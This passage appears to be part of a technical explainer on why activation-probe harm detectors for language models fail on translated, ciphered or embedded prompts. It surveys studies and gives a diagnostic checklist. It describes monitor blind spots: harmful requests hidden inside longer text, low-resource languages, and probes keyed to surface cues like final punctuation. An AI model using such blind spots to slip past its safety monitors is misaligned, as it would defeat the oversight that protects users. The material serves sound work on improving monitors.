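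A probe can fail to transfer solely because the model understands the text poorly. In the cipher experiments, the AUROCs of the same frozen probes rose from about 0.6 to 0.96 or higher once the model had learned to read the text. OMNIGuard's harm detection was also generally better in the languages and ciphers where the model was better at judging sentiment.

However, neither outcome of the test is conclusive. As with euphemisms, the question may prompt an understanding that the model hadn't reached at the layer the probe reads. A model can also do badly on a task in some language while its activations still hold a usable signal.

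### A probe trained on the altered prompts

Researchers can test whether the activations still contain a usable signal by training an own-language probe on labelled prompts in the altered form, at the same layer and token as the English probe, and testing it on other altered prompts. If it succeeds where the frozen English probe failed, the activations contained a signal that the English probe didn't use. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained probes within each language on harmful prompts and harmless counterparts matched for sentence structure and length. The probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.85 in the three better-resourced of the four language tiers, but scored near chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

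A small number of labels can be enough. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that, in 12 small models tested on English prompts, a direction calculated from the difference between class averages stopped improving at about 50 examples per class. Those prompts came from AdvBench and Alpaca, and harder ones might need more.

An own-language probe can succeed just by learning which words go with harm, so it still needs the retrained word-based classifier for comparison. If both reach 0.95, the frozen probe's failure may show only that its training data lacked those words.

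*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) used this kind of check before interpreting transfer results for grammar. The study trained probes in 17 languages and applied each one to the other languages. Accuracy within a language ranged from 0.375 in Hindi to 0.901 in Finnish, and the study excluded the four languages below 0.60. Otherwise, a failed transfer into Hindi would have looked like a difference between languages, even though a probe trained on Hindi also failed at the task. Any cutoff from 0.50 to 0.60 excluded the same four languages. Cutoffs from 0.65 to 0.75 excluded only German in addition, and this barely changed the correlation between transfer and the distance between languages.

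A comparison by Datta and colleagues shows how the own-language check can change the interpretation. They studied hallucination detectors, which predict whether a model's answer is false, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions. Some of the detectors are small neural networks that read the model's activations or attention scores as it begins its answer.

Scarce training data reduced the accuracy of answers much more than the performance of detectors. On questions about capital cities, average accuracy over the four models fell from 77% in English to about 28% in Bengali and 26% in Urdu. The AUROC of a detector that read activations, trained and tested in the same language, fell only from 0.79 to about 0.74 in Bengali and 0.70 in Urdu. The models' activations therefore often contained some sign that an answer was wrong, even in languages where most answers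 were wrong. Datta and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no decision is easier than producing the right words from a large vocabulary.

Comparing percentage drops makes the detectors look somewhat more robust than they were, because accuracy on open questions can fall almost to zero, while a useless detector still has an AUROC of 0.5. The multiple-choice questions allow a fairer comparison. On the humanities questions, accuracy fell from 66% in English to about 42% in Bengali, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.79 to about 0.62. Both lost roughly 60% of their margin over guessing, which gives 25% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.5. Low-resource languages hurt the detectors less than they hurt accuracy on the factual questions, but not clearly on the multiple-choice ones.

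The detectors did badly when they were trained only on English. The table gives the average AUROC on the capital-city questions for the version that uses attention scores. The last row is calculated from the published percentage drops.

| Training data | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language as the test | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| All five languages together | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
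| English only | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The English-only detectors were close to guessing in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, although detectors trained in those languages worked about as well as those trained in German. The model's activations therefore carried the signal, but the English detectors relied on features specific to English. They did considerably worse even in German, so scarce data can't be the only cause. These detectors looked for hallucination rather than harmfulness, and they read the start of an answer instead of the end of a request. Still, a harm probe with the same pattern of results would have serious surface dependence.

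### Which tokens and layers the probe reads

Own-language probes at the original layer and token will miss a signal at another layer or token. To test how much can depend on the token, Doda (2026, *Before the Last Token*) trained probes on the last token of plain harmful and harmless prompts, then placed held-out harmful requests, unchanged, inside longer text.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
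|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests caught inside longer text | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

These probes first compress the activations into 64 numbers, which might have been too few to capture the signal. Increasing this to 1,024 raised detection on the longer prompts by 5.8 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral but lowered it by 7.9 for OLMo3, so probe size isn't the main cause of the failure.

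Doda also rules out a threshold problem because a lower cut-off would flag even more XSTest prompts. That argument is weaker, because the XSTest prompts had no surrounding text. If such text lowers every score, harmless requests inside it would score lower too, and a separate cut-off for long prompts might work. Testing this would require harmless requests inside the same text, which the comparison didn't include.

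Doda could locate the original request inside 279 of the missed prompts across the three models, and in every one the probe scored above the cut-off at the request's own tokens. This seems to show that the signal was present and had faded by the last token. However, the probes' scores in the middle of a prompt were not reliable. Taking the highest score over all tokens flagged every long harmful prompt, but also every harmless XSTest prompt. On Llama, those harmless prompts had an average peak score of 0.998 and an average score of 0.229 at the last token. The high scores inside the harmful requests might therefore have come from the probe's behaviour at tokens it was never trained on, so a position sweep has to include harmless prompts.

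A statistical model of how activations change from one token to the next did better. Trained on the same plain prompts, it caught 97% to 98% of the long harmful prompts and flagged 6% to 15% of XSTest prompts. The missing control limits this result too, because the model could be reacting to unusual surrounding text.

Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of reducing a prompt to one vector at the same layer. One uses the last token's activations. The other, max-pooling, takes the largest value that each entry of the vector reaches at any token. On four small chat models, the harm directions from the two methods were on average 73° apart, where 0° means the same direction and 90° means unrelated. Both probes still did very well on English prompts, with average AUROCs of 0.99 on their own kind of vector. On the other kind, the max-pooling direction averaged 0.98 and the last-token direction averaged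 0.94.

The last-token and max-pooling probes mostly use different information. Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the activations and refitted the probes. The AUROC of the last-token probes fell by 0.19 to 0.40, while that of the max-pooling probes changed by at most 0.02. Two probes could therefore perform equally well in English but react differently to translation, so a failure by one is weak evidence about the other. The best layer also depended on the method. In the smallest Qwen model, which has 24 layers, it was layer 20 for max-pooling and layer 12 for the last token. All of these tests used short English prompts, so we don't yet know whether translation affects the two directions differently.

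A probe can also come to depend on surface wording because of how it combines token scores. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* found that streaming probes, which score a conversation using only the text so far, often reacted to isolated technical terms and raised false alarms in harmless discussions of biology. The usual method averages scores over each window of 16 tokens and lets the highest-scoring windows dominate the training signal, so one alarming word can decide the label. The study instead averaged the eight highest-scoring windows and, for harmless conversations, penalised scores that varied sharply between windows. Compared with a strong baseline, this raised AUROC from 0.974 to about 0.982, removing 31% of the remaining error, and increased the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate by about 36% in relative terms. Long expert conversations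 full of technical terms remained difficult.

Translation also changes how much text fits in a window with a fixed number of tokens. By Balani and Panda's token counts for Qwen2.5-7B, 16 tokens hold the equivalent of about 15 English words in Mandarin but only two in Telugu. If a probe learned to detect evidence spread over a phrase, each Telugu window might contain only part of one.

Besides choosing a layer, researchers can choose which part of it to read. Most probes read the residual stream, the running vector that comes out of a layer. *Segment-Level Coherence* also tested probes on what the attention step or the feed-forward step adds to that vector. For chemical weapons, probes on the feed-forward outputs did better than probes on the residual stream in all three models, by 6.6% to 12% on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates. For biological weapons, attention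 outputs worked best in two models and feed-forward outputs in the third.

A sweep over many layers and tokens can produce a good score by luck. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts and no signal, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06, so the best of 32 independent layers would average about 0.62. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer and token on one half of the altered prompts and reporting the score on the other half.

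### The checks in order

The cheap checks go first, and each later one assumes that the earlier ones have found no problem:

1. **Score without a threshold.** Calculate the AUROC for each language or encoding separately, with harmless prompts altered in the same way. If it is close to the English value, the scores have shifted. Reset the cut-off with a few labelled prompts and stop.
2. **Check the labels.** Ask readers of the language to relabel the altered prompts, or use back-translation if there are none. Drop the prompts whose labels changed and score the rest again. If the AUROC recovers, the alteration caused the failure.
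3. **Test comprehension.** Give the model a task in the same language or encoding. A score near guessing makes poor comprehension the likely cause, but run the next check anyway, because the activations may still hold a signal.
4. **Train an own-language probe** at the original layer and token, along with a word-based classifier on the same altered prompts.
5. **Sweep layers and tokens.** Train English probes and own-language probes at other places, choose the best on one half of the prompts and test it on the other.

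The results of the last two checks have to be read together, assuming that the frozen probe's AUROC is still low and the labels are right:

| Own-language probe, original place | Own-language probe, elsewhere | English probe, elsewhere | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any result | Poor | The English probe is surface-dependent, and so are English probes at the other places tested |
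| Good | Any result | Good | The original probe is surface-dependent, but another layer or token avoids the problem |
| Poor | Good | Good | The probe read the wrong place |
| Poor | Good | Poor | The signal has moved, and English probes can't find it there either |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The model probably doesn't represent the request well enough, especially if it failed the comprehension task |

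Only the first two rows justify calling the original probe surface-dependent. "Good" should mean clearly better than the word-based classifier trained on the same altered prompts, not just above 0.5. The verdict in the fourth row applies to English probes at the new place, because the original place held nothing for a probe to find.

In an invented example, a probe has an AUROC of 0.97 in English and 0.62 in Swahili. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so a new cut-off won't fix the drop. Reviewers find that 12 of 200 translations have the wrong label, but dropping them raises the Swahili score only to 0.64. The model picks the right summary of the Swahili prompts 91% of the time, which suggests it understands them. An own-language probe, trained on Swahili at the same layer and token, reaches 0.93, compared with 0.71 for a word-based classifier trained on the same prompts. The best English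 probe from the sweep reaches only 0.66 on Swahili. The original probe is therefore surface-dependent. If the own-language probe had reached only 0.65 at every layer and token, the 0.62 would instead have been evidence that the model handles Swahili poorly.

A test set of 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts is enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.64 from one of 0.92, because the standard errors are about 0.09 and 0.05. Distinguishing 0.90 from 0.93 would take hundreds of prompts.

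The procedure can show that a probe depends on surface features without showing which ones. Researchers can identify them by changing one feature at a time in English, where translation and comprehension are not in question. Punctuation is a good feature to test first. Llorente-Saguer found that every AdvBench prompt in the sample ended in a full stop or similar mark, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts. A rule that looked only at the final character separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. A probe that reads the last token of the request could learn this rule, while many word-based classifiers could not because they discard punctuation. The cue would survive translation into French or Swahili, but Hindi and Amharic have their own marks for the end of a sentence, and Thai usually has none. The probe could then appear to detect harm in some languages and not in others. Llorente-Saguer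 removed the final punctuation from every prompt before training, which takes one line of code.
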